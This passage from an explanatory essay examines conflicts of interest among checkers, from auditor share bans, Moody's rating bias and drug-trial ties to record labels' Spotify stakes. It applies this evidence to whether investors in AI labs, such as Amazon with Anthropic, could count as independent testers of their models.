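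More changes may follow. Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, said in June 2026 that the SEC was updating its guidance and reviewing whether the rules still suited a market in which AI and private equity were changing accounting firms. He denied any plan to weaken the rules (Ho, 2026, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*). McKenna does not believe the denial and sees the review as another round of deregulation. Hohl has also raised the problem of indirect ties, in which an accounting firm forms a partnership with a company it does not audit, and that company relies on another that the firm does audit. A firm that markets an AI lab's model could face this problem if it audits the cloud company that runs the model.

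### Why the ban on shares has no minimum size

A single Anthropic share could hardly sway a wealthy partner at an accounting firm, yet owning one would disqualify that partner from working on Anthropic's audit. The best defence of such a strict rule is that auditors lose very little by it, since they can invest in thousands of other companies.

If auditors could own small holdings in a client, somebody would also have to decide when a holding was large enough to matter. The holder would usually decide first, and would be the person least able to decide impartially. With a limit of zero, a firm only has to compare its client list with its staff's investments.

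Owning shares in a client would align an auditor with only some of the people who rely on the audit, even if it also gave the auditor a financial reason to catch fraud. If a company overstates its profits, its current shareholders can gain by selling before anyone finds out, while buyers and lenders lose. The ban also covers options, which can create the opposite bias because an auditor could use them to bet on a fall in the client's share price.

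Even a simple ban on owning shares needs enforcement. In January 2000 the SEC published an outside lawyer's review of share ownership at PricewaterhouseCoopers (now PwC), the largest accounting firm at the time. The firm's US staff had reported 8,064 breaches of the independence rules, and 1,301 of its 2,698 partners admitted to at least one. Spot checks suggested that about three-quarters of the partners had left out at least one breach. The review did not assess audit quality, so it cannot show whether those holdings made anyone less critical of a client. It does show that self-reporting misses many breaches, even among accountants subject to a clear rule.

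Ten months later, the SEC overhauled Rule 2-01 and reduced the number of people whose investments count. Its *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* also added a limited exception for inadvertent breaches at firms with good internal controls. These changes made it easier for large firms to comply, but the ban remained absolute for the people closest to an audit.

### Why the client may still pay the auditor

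A fee can create a much larger incentive than a small shareholding. Suppose an accounting firm makes $2 million a year in profit from a client, and a critical opinion would add a 10% risk of losing the client for five years. The opinion would cost the firm an expected $1 million. If the firm also owned $10,000 of the client's shares, and the opinion cut their price by a fifth, it would lose another $2,000. The law bans the shares but allows the fee, even though the fee in this example creates an incentive 500 times as large.

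Defenders of fees point out that an auditor's pay for the year does not rise with the client's profits, whereas the value of shares does. The SEC is stricter about fees that lack this difference. It bans fees that depend on the result of the work, and its staff warn in *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* that large fees left unpaid for a long time may make the auditor appear to have a direct interest in the client's results, much like any other creditor. But a fixed fee removes only part of the incentive to please the client, because a dissatisfied client can hire a different auditor next year.

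The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 is the best-known evidence that a single client's fees can matter even to a large accounting firm with many clients and a reputation to protect. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for other work, such as consulting. That was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, but Enron was one of the largest clients of Andersen's Houston office. When partners met in February 2001 to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept it, although they knew that its accounting was aggressive.

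The Enron case does not prove that the fees caused Andersen's failure, since the auditors might also have been careless or deceived. But share ownership played no known part in the scandal, so a ban on shares could not have prevented it. The case also suggests that a firm's total revenue is a poor measure of the pressure on the people who make the decision. Amazon's total revenue may be a poor measure for the same reason if the executive responsible for the Anthropic partnership decides whether to report a danger.

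Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms and can punish them, as Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB* describes. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it required lead partners to hand over each client after five years. It gave the power to hire, pay and dismiss the auditor to a committee of independent directors instead of management. When an auditor leaves, the company must announce it in a public filing, which makes it harder to dismiss a critical auditor quietly. Debevoise's *Governance Considerations for Replacing External Auditors* (2026) sets out this requirement in detail.

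In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from another part of the act, which requires an outside auditor to test their safeguards against false accounts, as Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards* (2026) reported.

The client still pays the auditor, mainly because someone has to. A regulator or stock exchange could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did in a trial with pollution auditors in India. Auditors would then depend less on their clients, but the body assigning the work could have its own biases. Auditors need an income but don't need to own shares in their clients, and a complete ban on shares is easy to check. These reasons explain the law's treatment of shares better than any evidence that shares bias people more than fees do.

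### What would happen if the rule applied to AI safety

The SEC's authority over auditor independence concerns "the audit of the financial statements of public companies", as its chief accountant put it in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC’s Chief Accountant Speaks on SEC and PCAOB Developments*. Rule 2-01 therefore does not stop a lab's shareholder from testing the lab's models for dangers. It is still useful to ask which checkers of AI labs would pass the same independence tests.

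Under the auditor rules, Amazon would fail as a tester of Anthropic's models on all the main grounds. It owns shares in Anthropic, and the ban covers every direct investment, even one without votes. It has also lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, and it has a direct business relationship with Anthropic because it resells Claude. If Amazon tested the security of a model running on its own machines, it would also be checking its own work. Selling the shares and notes would therefore not be enough to make Amazon independent. SpaceX has no reported stake in Anthropic, but it would probably fail too because of its $45 billion computing contract.

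If Amazon failed these tests, it could still keep its shares and look for flaws. Audit law lets anyone own part of a company and complain about its accounts, but an owner cannot provide the independent opinion that others rely on. Under a similar rule for AI, Amazon could still warn the government about a dangerous model, but Anthropic could not cite Amazon's approval as independent evidence that a model was safe. Such a rule would burden the labs much less than a ban on strategic investors, who have supplied much of their money.

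A third-party evaluator, an organisation outside the lab that tests its models, could pass the independence rules for financial auditors even if the lab chose it and paid it a fixed fee. It would fail if it took any payment in shares, if the lab owned part of it, if its fee depended on a favourable result, or if it had designed the safeguards it was testing. The whole organisation would also be disqualified if one of its testers were married to a lab employee who held shares in the lab.

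A harder case is a tester who owns shares in Amazon. Rule 2-01 bars an auditor from investing in a company that has significant influence over the client if the company's stake in the client is material to the company. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is probably material, given how much it has added to Amazon's recent profits. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, which counts against significant influence. But US accounting standards also treat large transactions between two companies and technological dependence as signs of influence, and Amazon and Anthropic have both. To be safe, an evaluator would have to restrict its testers' investments in the cloud companies as well as the labs.

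If journalists were held to the auditor's standard, one who owned a single Anthropic share would not count as independent when reporting on Anthropic, while one who held it through an ordinary diversified fund normally would. Paying for a Claude subscription would not matter. But if a newspaper accepted Anthropic shares in return for the use of its articles, the paper itself would have a direct investment, and none of its coverage of Anthropic would count as independent, even by reporters who owned no shares and knew nothing about the deal. Taking cash instead would remove the investment, but the licence would probably still count as a direct business relationship.

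## What have studies found about checkers who have a financial interest?

Researchers cannot easily measure how owning shares in a client would affect an auditor, because the law bans auditors from owning them. Credit rating and medical research offer better evidence, since checkers in those fields, or their owners, often have a stake in the result. Most studies find that checkers with a financial interest reach more favourable verdicts, but few separate the effect of ownership from that of fees. The experiments test the effects of fees and loyalty to a client rather than shares.

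### Moody's after it became a separate company

A credit rating agency grades bonds, which are tradable loans, by how likely the borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the rating, so the agencies face the same conflict over fees as auditors do. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that the two largest agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), both settled with the US government for helping to cause the 2008 financial crisis by inflating the ratings of mortgage-backed bonds.

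Moody's was a division of Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, until October 2000, when it became a separate, publicly traded company. Eric Kolchinsky, a former managing director, said that its culture had once resembled a university department's but changed to one that "values revenues at all costs". *Did going public impair Moody's credit ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2014) tested whether its ratings became more generous after that.

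The researchers used S&P's ratings as a benchmark. A recession or a change in the kinds of companies that borrow should affect both agencies' ratings, so a change in the gap between them suggests that something happened at one of the agencies. The researchers measured the gap in notches, the steps of the rating scale, such as the step from A+ to AA−.

The 2013 draft of the study found that Moody's rated 5,722 new bonds from 1995 to 1999 an average of 0.30 notches lower than S&P did. It rated 2,783 new bonds from 2001 to 2005 an average of 0.29 notches higher. S&P's own standards did not appear to change, so most of the 0.59-notch shift came from Moody's. The shift was larger for important clients, and the study found little evidence that the more generous ratings were more accurate.

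This study cannot separate the incentive created by ownership from the one created by fees. After 2000, the value of the shares Moody's managers held depended on the ratings business alone, and the managers could increase that value by winning more fees from borrowers. The study also relies on a single event, as Kedia and colleagues acknowledge, so anything else that changed at Moody's but not at S&P around 2000 could explain the result.

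### Moody's and its largest shareholders

A second study comes closer to measuring the effect of ownership alone. Between 2001 and 2010, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, and Davis Selected Advisors, a fund manager, together owned about 23.5% of Moody's. They also owned shares in many companies whose bonds Moody's rated. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found that Moody's rated these companies' bonds more favourably than its rivals S&P or Fitch did.

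An earlier version of the study, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou's *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (2015), covered 9,550 new bonds, including 927 from companies that were significant holdings of Berkshire or Davis. After adjusting for the borrower's size, debt, profits and other characteristics, the researchers found that Moody's favoured these 927 bonds by 0.47 notches relative to S&P. They estimated that this saved the borrower about $400,000 a year in interest on an average bond of $325 million. Investors did not appear to discount the favourable ratings.

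The bias grew with the shareholders' financial interest. It reached 0.73 notches for the tenth of these companies in which Berkshire and Davis held the largest stakes. It was also larger for Berkshire's companies (0.59) than for Davis's (0.45), and Berkshire owned more than twice as much of Moody's as Davis did. Companies held by other large shareholders, whose large stakes in Moody's had lasted less than three years, received no significant advantage.

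Moody's was also slower to downgrade bonds from companies linked to its two main shareholders. In 398 cases, Moody's and S&P made the same downgrade within a year of each other. Relative to S&P, Moody's took about 71 days longer when the bond came from a linked company. A similar delay in reporting a dangerous AI model could do harm even if the eventual report were accurate.

Kedia and colleagues tested whether Buffett's companies got high ratings because he chooses sound ones. They looked at companies in which Berkshire and Davis had already invested before Moody's became independent in 2000, and found that Moody's favoured those companies only after that date. They also used estimates of default risk based on share prices and the cost of insuring against default to check whether Moody's had better information about the companies, and found no sign that it did.

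The researchers could not check the ratings against actual defaults, the most direct test, because none of the 927 bonds defaulted within two years. Moody's may have been too generous, or S&P too strict. The study also gives no direct evidence that Berkshire or Davis asked for favours. Their holdings were public, so Moody's staff could have known which companies mattered to them without being told.

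Moody's told the Financial Times that share ownership has "absolutely no bearing on our ratings actions" and that it keeps its analysts separate from its commercial staff. But in 2011 the SEC found that two of the larger rating agencies had no specific policies for rating a borrower that was also a significant shareholder.

Moody's also downgraded its largest shareholder, Berkshire, in April 2009, cutting its rating by two notches from Aaa to Aa2 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). Berkshire and its subsidiaries were already on credit watch elsewhere, so the downgrade was less surprising. A single downgrade is compatible with an average bias of half a notch, but it shows that a large stake did not protect Berkshire completely.

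A later preprint, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, tested the result with a different method. It compared Moody's ratings of companies linked to Berkshire with an estimate of what those ratings would have been if Moody's had not become independent, and found a significant and lasting increase. This supports the original finding, but the evidence comes from the same case.

The evidence from S&P is weaker. Its parent company, McGraw-Hill, had one comparable long-term shareholder, Goldman Sachs, for only nine months of the ten-year period. The 2015 draft reported that S&P significantly favoured companies in which Goldman had large investments, but the published study calls this "some weak evidence". Most of the evidence that ownership biases credit ratings therefore comes from one agency and two shareholders.

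Amazon's tie to Anthropic is more direct than Moody's tie to the companies it rated. Moody's conflict arose through its shareholders, who also owned shares in those companies. A closer parallel would be a firm that tested Claude and was part-owned by Google, which also owns part of Anthropic. Regulators have treated such links as disqualifying before. When Security Pacific Bank proposed buying the rating agency Duff and Phelps in 1984, the Federal Reserve ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

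### Researchers who test drugs

A researcher testing whether a company's drug works may own shares in that company or receive fees from it. In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) examined a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013. They searched for financial ties between each trial's lead researchers and the drug's manufacturer, and counted a trial as positive if the drug met the trial's main goal.

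Of the 132 trials with a financial tie, 78% had positive results, compared with 52% of the 63 trials without one. After adjusting for industry funding, the odds of a positive result were 3.6 times as high for trials with a tie (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.7).

Of the 397 lead researchers, 39% had received payments for advice and 10% owned stock. Ahn and colleagues did not report a separate effect for stock. They also found 34 researchers whose ties did not appear in the published trial, even though the journal had given them a chance to declare them.

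The difference between 78% and 52% does not prove that the ties biased the results. A company may hire the leading experts on its most promising drugs, and negative trials are sometimes never published. Ahn and colleagues did not assess the trials' quality, although adjusting for features such as size and design made little difference.

*Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome* (Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, 2017) examined stock ownership separately from fees, using 509 trials published in three leading medical journals between 2013 and 2015. In 81 of them, at least one author declared owning stock in the company that funded the trial. The new treatment did significantly better than the alternative in 75% of those 81 trials, compared with 40% of the others.

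After adjusting for funding and other ties, the odds of a favourable result were 3.5 times as high when an author owned stock (confidence interval 1.6 to 7.9). Personal fees had no clear effect. These results seem to support the distinction in audit law between a shareholding and a fee.

But many of the shareholders may have been company employees, who often receive stock from their employers. Of the trials funded by industry alone, 76% had a company employee as an author. Trials with only industry funding also made up 74 of the 81 with a declared stockholder. The researchers tried to adjust for both employment and funding, but statistical methods cannot reliably separate ties that overlap this much. The result is therefore weak evidence about outsiders who own shares.

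Some studies have found no effect. Aneja and colleagues, cited by Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado, found that authors' declared conflicts were not associated with the results of major cardiovascular trials. *The ties that bind* (Lundh and Bero, 2017) describes the evidence on trial authors as conflicting, partly because researchers with financial ties also tend to run industry-funded trials. Ahn and colleagues suggest that some studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

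Financial interests can also make researchers' verdicts harsher. *Factors Associated with Results and Conclusions of Trials of Thiazolidinediones*, a study of trials of two diabetes drugs, found less favourable results when a competitor had sponsored the trial. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined trials comparing statins, a type of cholesterol drug, with other drugs. The odds of a significant result favouring the tested drug were about 20 times as high when its maker paid for the trial, though this estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4 to 93.

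Neither study measures the effect of owning shares, because sponsorship is a funding tie. But they suggest that a rival is not a neutral checker either, and there is no guarantee that Google's rivalry with Anthropic would exactly offset the effect of its stake.

### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger volunteered for a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Diet and medicine controlled his mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. The trial was meant to test the treatment's safety rather than cure him. Doctors gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the faulty gene. He had a severe immune reaction and died four days later.

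James Wilson led the university institute that had developed the treatment. He had also founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute and could commercialise its discoveries. Wilson and the university both owned shares in Genovo. When another company bought it in 2000, Wilson's shares were reportedly worth $13.5 million and the university's $1.4 million.

The US Food and Drug Administration found serious failures in the trial. The team had treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and it had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients. The consent form left out the deaths of monkeys that had received high doses of a similar treatment. In 2005 the university and a partner hospital together paid just over $1 million to settle government allegations about the research, without admitting wrongdoing.

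The university had known about Wilson's stake and had kept him from recruiting or treating patients. The consent form disclosed that Wilson, the university and Genovo had a financial interest in the trial's success. Neither step prevented the failures. Disclosure may sometimes make matters worse. Ahn and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

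Investigators never showed that the shares caused any of the failures. Wilson could have made money from a successful treatment, but he and his colleagues could also have gained scientific prestige and helped children with a deadly disease. Any of these motives could lead a team to play down warning signs. It is also unclear whether Genovo's owners stood to gain from ignoring a danger, because a patient's death was one of the worst things that could happen to a gene therapy company. If the shares did influence anyone, they may have made the danger seem smaller than it was.

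### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that a financial tie can cause false reports comes from a randomised experiment on auditors' fees. In Gujarat, a state in western India, certain polluting factories must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report the results to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly assigned about half of the study's 473 factories to the new system.

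Under the new system, the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories normally paid about 24,000 rupees. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' readings also received higher pay.

Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution standard. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues. The usual fee was often too low to pay for proper measurements, so some auditors probably didn't take any.

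The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so their behaviour depended on the system and not just on their honesty or skill.

Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions the most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity. More truthful reports would probably have achieved less if the regulator had been unable to punish polluters.

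Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or higher pay. The experiment also did not test the effect of owning shares. An auditor paid from a central fund no longer depends on the factory for income, but an investor with a stake in an AI lab would still have that stake no matter who assigned or paid for the lab's tests.

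### Bias without intent

Some of the auditors in Gujarat must have known their reports were false, but a checker can also be biased without realising it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction". It argues that pressure on professionals to slant their conclusions builds up gradually, and that most of them sincerely believe their judgements are justified. The paper draws on earlier psychological research but does not test its theory with a new experiment.

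Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested a similar idea on 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm. Each auditor read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half of them that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor.

Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. No money depended on their answers, so being on the company's side seems to have been enough to influence them. The difference was statistically significant but fairly small, and the cases were hypothetical.

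The auditors may also have been more careful than usual. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and their firm had recently hired them from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after the Enron scandal. The effect might be larger among auditors who do not know they are in a study of independence.

Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments, with participants who were not auditors, to find out whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants advised the buyer or the seller of a company on its value, then privately estimated it. They could earn a bonus if their private estimate was close to that of impartial experts, so they had a reason to drop any exaggeration. Their private estimates were still biased towards their client's side. However, the bonus was small. In one experiment it was $3, or $6 for participants who chose to bet on being more accurate.

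In another experiment, described by Newswise, Koch and Salterio gave 144 experienced German auditors a case containing errors and difficult judgement calls. Auditors who felt a greater affinity for the client proposed smaller corrections to its accounts. Pressure from the client and pressure from their own firm both made auditors less critical, the Smith School of Business reports. The researchers measured the auditors' affinity for the client but did not assign it at random, so other differences between the auditors could explain part of the result.

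*The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* argues that impartial auditing is psychologically impossible under current arrangements. The Gujarat results suggest a less pessimistic conclusion, since auditors became much more truthful when their incentives changed. But the two findings may concern different problems, because random checks can deter an auditor from inventing a reading but may have less effect on one who sincerely favours the client when judging an ambiguous case.

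Testing an AI model involves both kinds of work. Checking whether a particular prompt produces working attack code is close to a measurement, and another tester can repeat it. Deciding whether the model is safe enough to release is a judgement, and a financial stake is more likely to bias it unconsciously because a tester can find respectable reasons for either answer.

### What carries over to AI labs

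The table compares the main results. The last column shows what the researchers used as a yardstick.

| Study | Tie | Main result | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kedia and colleagues, 2014 | Ownership and fees | Ratings rose by 0.59 notches relative to S&P's | S&P's ratings of the same bonds |
| Kedia and colleagues, 2017 | Ownership, through shared shareholders | Ratings were 0.47 notches more favourable | S&P's ratings of the same bonds |
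| Ahn and colleagues | Both, but mostly fees | 78% of trials were positive with a tie, 52% without | Trials by researchers without ties |
| Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado | Ownership, adjusted for fees | 75% of trials were favourable with stock, 40% without | Trials without a declared stockholder |
| Duflo and colleagues | Fees | A new system cut false reports by 80% | Repeated measurements |
| Moore and colleagues | An imagined client relationship | Auditors approved 29% of accounts for the company, 21% for an investor | The same cases with a different client |

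The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI labs, so a checker that would profit from a lab's success is likely to judge the lab's models more favourably than one that would not. Research has found a similar bias in newspapers, which give less coverage to safety recalls by car makers that advertise with them. But the evidence is stronger for fees than for shares, so a cloud company that sold its shares in Anthropic but still had it as a customer would probably keep much of its bias.

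The size of the effect is much harder to apply to AI. Moody's favoured its shareholders' companies by about half a step on a scale of roughly 20 steps. A bias of that size would rarely make an obviously dangerous model look safe, but it could decide a close case, such as whether a model is just good enough at hacking to need stronger safeguards. Amazon's direct stake might create a larger bias than Moody's indirect one. But unlike a rating agency, a cloud company that hosts a model has its own systems to protect, which might reduce the bias.

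An investor in an AI lab can also choose to say nothing. Moody's had to publish a rating for each bond in the study, so researchers could compare it with S&P's. Nobody requires Amazon to publish an opinion of every Claude model. If Amazon found a danger and kept quiet, researchers would have no opinion to examine, so studies of published opinions may miss the most important effect of a financial stake.

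The studies also provide little evidence on how hard owners look for problems, because a bond rating or a trial result does not show how much effort went into it. Private warnings seldom appear in the data either. The studies therefore cannot show whether a stake encourages investors to find flaws and report them privately, as the reporting model predicts.

Measuring bias in AI testing would be difficult even if every checker had to publish its findings, because testers have no agreed measure of how safe a model is. Pollution auditors and back-checkers can measure the same chemicals with the same equipment. AI testers can disagree about which dangers to test for, how hard to try to make the model misbehave, and how bad a result has to be before it matters. A second tester with no stake in the lab could provide a comparison, as S&P did in the Moody's studies, but if the two testers disagreed,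 researchers would not know which was right.

Accident rates would eventually provide a better measure, but serious accidents may be too rare to reveal a difference. If 2% of the models approved by testers with a financial stake later caused a serious accident, compared with 1% of those approved by independent testers, researchers would need about 2,300 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

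## What happened when record labels took shares in Spotify?

Record labels negotiate with streaming services on behalf of their artists. In 2008, the largest labels licensed their catalogues to Spotify, a two-year-old Swedish streaming company, and became shareholders in it. Artists earned royalties when people played their songs, but their contracts usually gave them no right to a share of the stock. Some artists later accused the labels of accepting lower royalties in return for shares.

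The labels deny the accusation, and it has not gone to trial. If it is true, the labels used shares to profit at the expense of people who relied on them. An investor in an AI lab could similarly harm the public by keeping quiet about a danger.

### The bargain of 2008

The four major labels of the time (Universal, Sony, Warner and EMI) bought shares in Spotify, as did Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Together they paid €8,804 for 18% of the company, according to Billboard's *Universal Music Beats $750M Lawsuit Over Spotify Equity*. That price valued all of Spotify at about €49,000.

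Judge Jennifer Rochon's *Opinion and Order* (2023) sets out the share counts from a later lawsuit against Universal. The labels allegedly bought 352,176 Spotify shares at about 3.5 cents each. Universal got 97,927 of them and EMI 39,131, which implies stakes of about 5% and 2%. Universal's shares would have cost about $3,400.

€49,000 is not a plausible market price for Spotify, so the labels probably gave it something besides cash, most likely their music. That would make this a licence-for-equity deal, in which a rights holder takes shares as part of the payment for its content. Universal disputes that its shares were part of the payment for its licence.

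Even if they were, the labels may not have given up any royalties. Spotify could not offer a credible service without the major labels' catalogues, so the labels may have had enough bargaining power to demand shares on top of full royalties.

The labels' stakes shrank over the next decade. Universal acquired EMI's shares when it bought EMI's recorded-music business in 2012, but its combined stake was down to 3.5% by February 2021, according to *Music Streaming* (Antal, Fletcher and Ormosi, 2021). Sony owned 5.7% when Spotify went public in April 2018. It sold half of its shares that year and had 2.9% left in 2021. Warner sold its whole stake in August 2018 for $504 million. If Warner got the same price per share as Sony, its stake was just under 2% of Spotify.

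### Would a label gain from accepting lower royalties?

Suppose a label owns 5% of Spotify and passes on 25% of its royalties to artists. If it accepts $100 million less in royalties, the artists lose $25 million and the label loses $75 million. Spotify keeps the $100 million, which raises the value of the label's shares by about $5 million, ignoring tax. The label does not have to share that gain with its artists, but it is still $70 million worse off. It would need to own more than 75% of Spotify to profit from the lower rate.

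A label could profit much more easily if Spotify gave it new shares in exchange for the lower rate. If those shares were worth $90 million, the label would gain $15 million overall, because it would give up only $75 million of its own income. Spotify would gain $10 million, and the artists would lose $25 million.

Stock worth between $75 million and $100 million would benefit both companies at the artists' expense. If the artists were entitled to half of the royalties, the range would widen to between $50 million and $100 million.

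A small stake is therefore good evidence that a label would not cut its royalties just to raise Spotify's share price, but the label could still have accepted lower royalties to get the stake.

### The *American Idol* lawsuit

19 Recordings represented singers from the television contest *American Idol*, including Kelly Clarkson and Clay Aiken. It sued Sony over royalties in 2014 and tried to add a claim about Spotify in June 2015. The singers said Sony had underpaid them by about $10 million in total, as Roberts (2015) reported in *Record labels’ ties to Spotify draw fire in American Idol lawsuit*.

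19 Recordings alleged that Spotify paid Sony much less per stream than Spotify's competitors did, and that Sony accepted this because it owned more than 5% of Spotify. It also alleged that Sony took part of its payment in advertising space on Spotify, which it could resell without paying royalties. Sony could then keep all of the advertising's value, as with the new shares in the example above.

According to Cooke (2015), in *Sony Music on Spotify equity issue*, Sony replied that it had no duty to "structure its affairs in whatever way yields the greatest royalties for 19". It also said that nothing suggested it had ever accepted below-market rates from a streaming service. Sony argued that negotiators often accept less of one kind of payment in return for more of another, and that it was free to do so even if 19 lost out.

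In *19 Recordings Limited v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2016), Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein refused to let 19 Recordings add the Spotify claim. He assumed that Sony owned at most 6% of Spotify and ruled that a stake that small could not support an inference of self-dealing. He compared it with earlier cases in which stakes of 15.8%, 22% and 34% had not been enough to show control of a company.

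Those cases are a poor guide to whether a stake creates a conflict of interest, because a shareholder with 5% can profit from its shares without controlling Spotify. Roberts had also doubted that Sony would cheat its artists for the sake of a small stake in Spotify. That doubt is reasonable if Sony already had the shares, but less so if it got them by accepting lower royalties.

Gorenstein gave more weight to the fact that 19 had not alleged that Sony's total payment from Spotify, including advertising and other benefits, was below market value. But artists can lose even when the total is fair. If a label swaps $100 million in royalties for $100 million in shares, it gets full value for its music, but its artists lose their $25 million cut of the royalties.

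Sony's contract with 19 allowed that kind of swap. It gave Sony "sole and absolute discretion" over licensing and said 19 had no claim to income that Sony received "on a general or label basis", meaning income not tied to a particular recording. Gorenstein was deciding only whether the conduct 19 alleged would breach the contract, so he did not determine what Sony had given up for its shares or advertising.

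The two sides settled the rest of the case in January 2018, as Cooke (2018) reported in *Sony settles in dispute over royalties received by some American Idols*.

### The Black Sheep lawsuit

Andres Titus and William McLean, the hip-hop duo Black Sheep, brought a similar case against Universal in January 2023. They alleged that Universal had secretly accepted lower royalties in return for its Spotify shares and owed its artists about $750 million. Their 1990 contract entitled them to half of certain receipts from their recordings. Universal called the claims "patently false and absurd".

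Rochon dismissed the case that November. The contract gave Universal an unlimited right to license the duo's music, so accepting a lower rate would not have broken it. The duo also had no right to any of the Spotify shares, because the contract covered only income "solely attributable" to their own recordings, and Universal had licensed its whole catalogue at once.

Most of the claims were also too late. The contract gave the duo two years to challenge a royalty payment, so they could sue only over payments made after January 2021. They argued that Universal had hidden the shares by leaving them off royalty statements, but Rochon ruled that this omission was not enough to extend the deadline. Artists could therefore lose the right to sue before they found out about the shares.

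### Did Spotify pay the labels too little?

Low payments per stream are weak evidence that the labels accepted a bad deal. Antal and colleagues found that other popular services, apart from YouTube's video site, seemed to pay slightly more per stream than Spotify. But the services, including Spotify, pay labels a share of their revenue, so the payment per stream falls when subscribers listen more or pay less. For example, a Spotify subscription in India cost about a tenth as much as one in Denmark. A label could therefore negotiate the same percentage from two services and get less per stream from one of them.

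A better test would compare the labels' contracts after 2018, when Warner had sold its Spotify shares, Sony had sold half and Universal had sold none. If the shares made labels more lenient, Warner should have bargained harder in its next licence renewal than Universal did. Outsiders cannot make that comparison because the contracts are confidential.

Antal and colleagues raise nearly the opposite concern, that the shares may have helped the major labels get better deals. That would hurt independent labels and their artists, while the majors' own artists might even benefit.

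In February 2021, members of the UK Parliament's Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked independent labels whether the major labels' licences and stakes in Spotify had brought them favourable treatment in its playlists. Rupert Skellett of Beggars Group, an independent music company, replied, "We cannot even speculate," because the deals were "top secret". The committee's chair said witnesses hoped there was no such favouritism but nobody knew (*Oral evidence*, 2021).

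The committee also wrote to the major labels about its concerns, and Music Business Worldwide published their answers. Universal said that its shares carried no votes and that it had no seat on Spotify's board and no influence over Spotify's decisions on licensing or playlists. Sony called its stake "nominal" and said it had no control over the company.

Those answers concern the labels' influence over Spotify, but the artists had complained about how the shares influenced the labels, which does not depend on votes. Only Warner addressed this complaint directly, saying that its former stake "had no influence on our behaviour".

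### Who got the money from the shares

Although the courts found that artists had no right to the shares, all three labels promised them some of the proceeds. Business Insider's *A major record label just addressed some artists' biggest fear about Spotify* reported that before Warner sold its stake, its chief executive, Steve Cooper, promised to divide the artists' part in line with their streaming payments. Sony at first insisted that it did not have to share such income, but Cooke writes that it changed its position once the labels' side payments from streaming services had become a wider issue in the industry. Public pressure seems to have helped artists more than their contracts did.

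A promise to share the proceeds with artists can remove a label's incentive to swap royalties for stock. In the earlier example, the label gave up $75 million of its own income for shares worth $90 million. If it had to pass on 25% of the proceeds to artists, it would keep only $67.5 million and lose from the swap. Spotify would have to offer more than $100 million in stock for the label to gain, and that would cost Spotify more than it saved.

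But the promise can only affect a deal if the label makes it before negotiating. Universal made its promise in March 2018, ten years after it got the shares, so the promise could discourage a bad bargain in later contracts but could not have influenced the 2008 one.

The labels also treated artists' debts differently. Labels often pay artists an advance and then keep their royalties until the advance is repaid. Sony ignored these debts when it shared the Spotify money, but Warner put an artist's share toward the debt. An artist who still owed $100,000 and was due $20,000 from the sale would have received $20,000 in cash from Sony. Warner would have paid the same artist no cash and reduced the debt to $80,000.

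Universal has promised to follow Sony's approach for all its artists. Taylor Swift made this a condition of signing with the label in November 2018.

Universal kept all its Spotify shares until 2026. At the end of 2025 it owned 3.1% of the company, worth €3.2 billion. In April 2026 it announced that it would sell half the stake, three weeks after the investment firm Pershing Square made a takeover bid that involved selling all of it. Universal will use its part of the proceeds to buy back its own shares.

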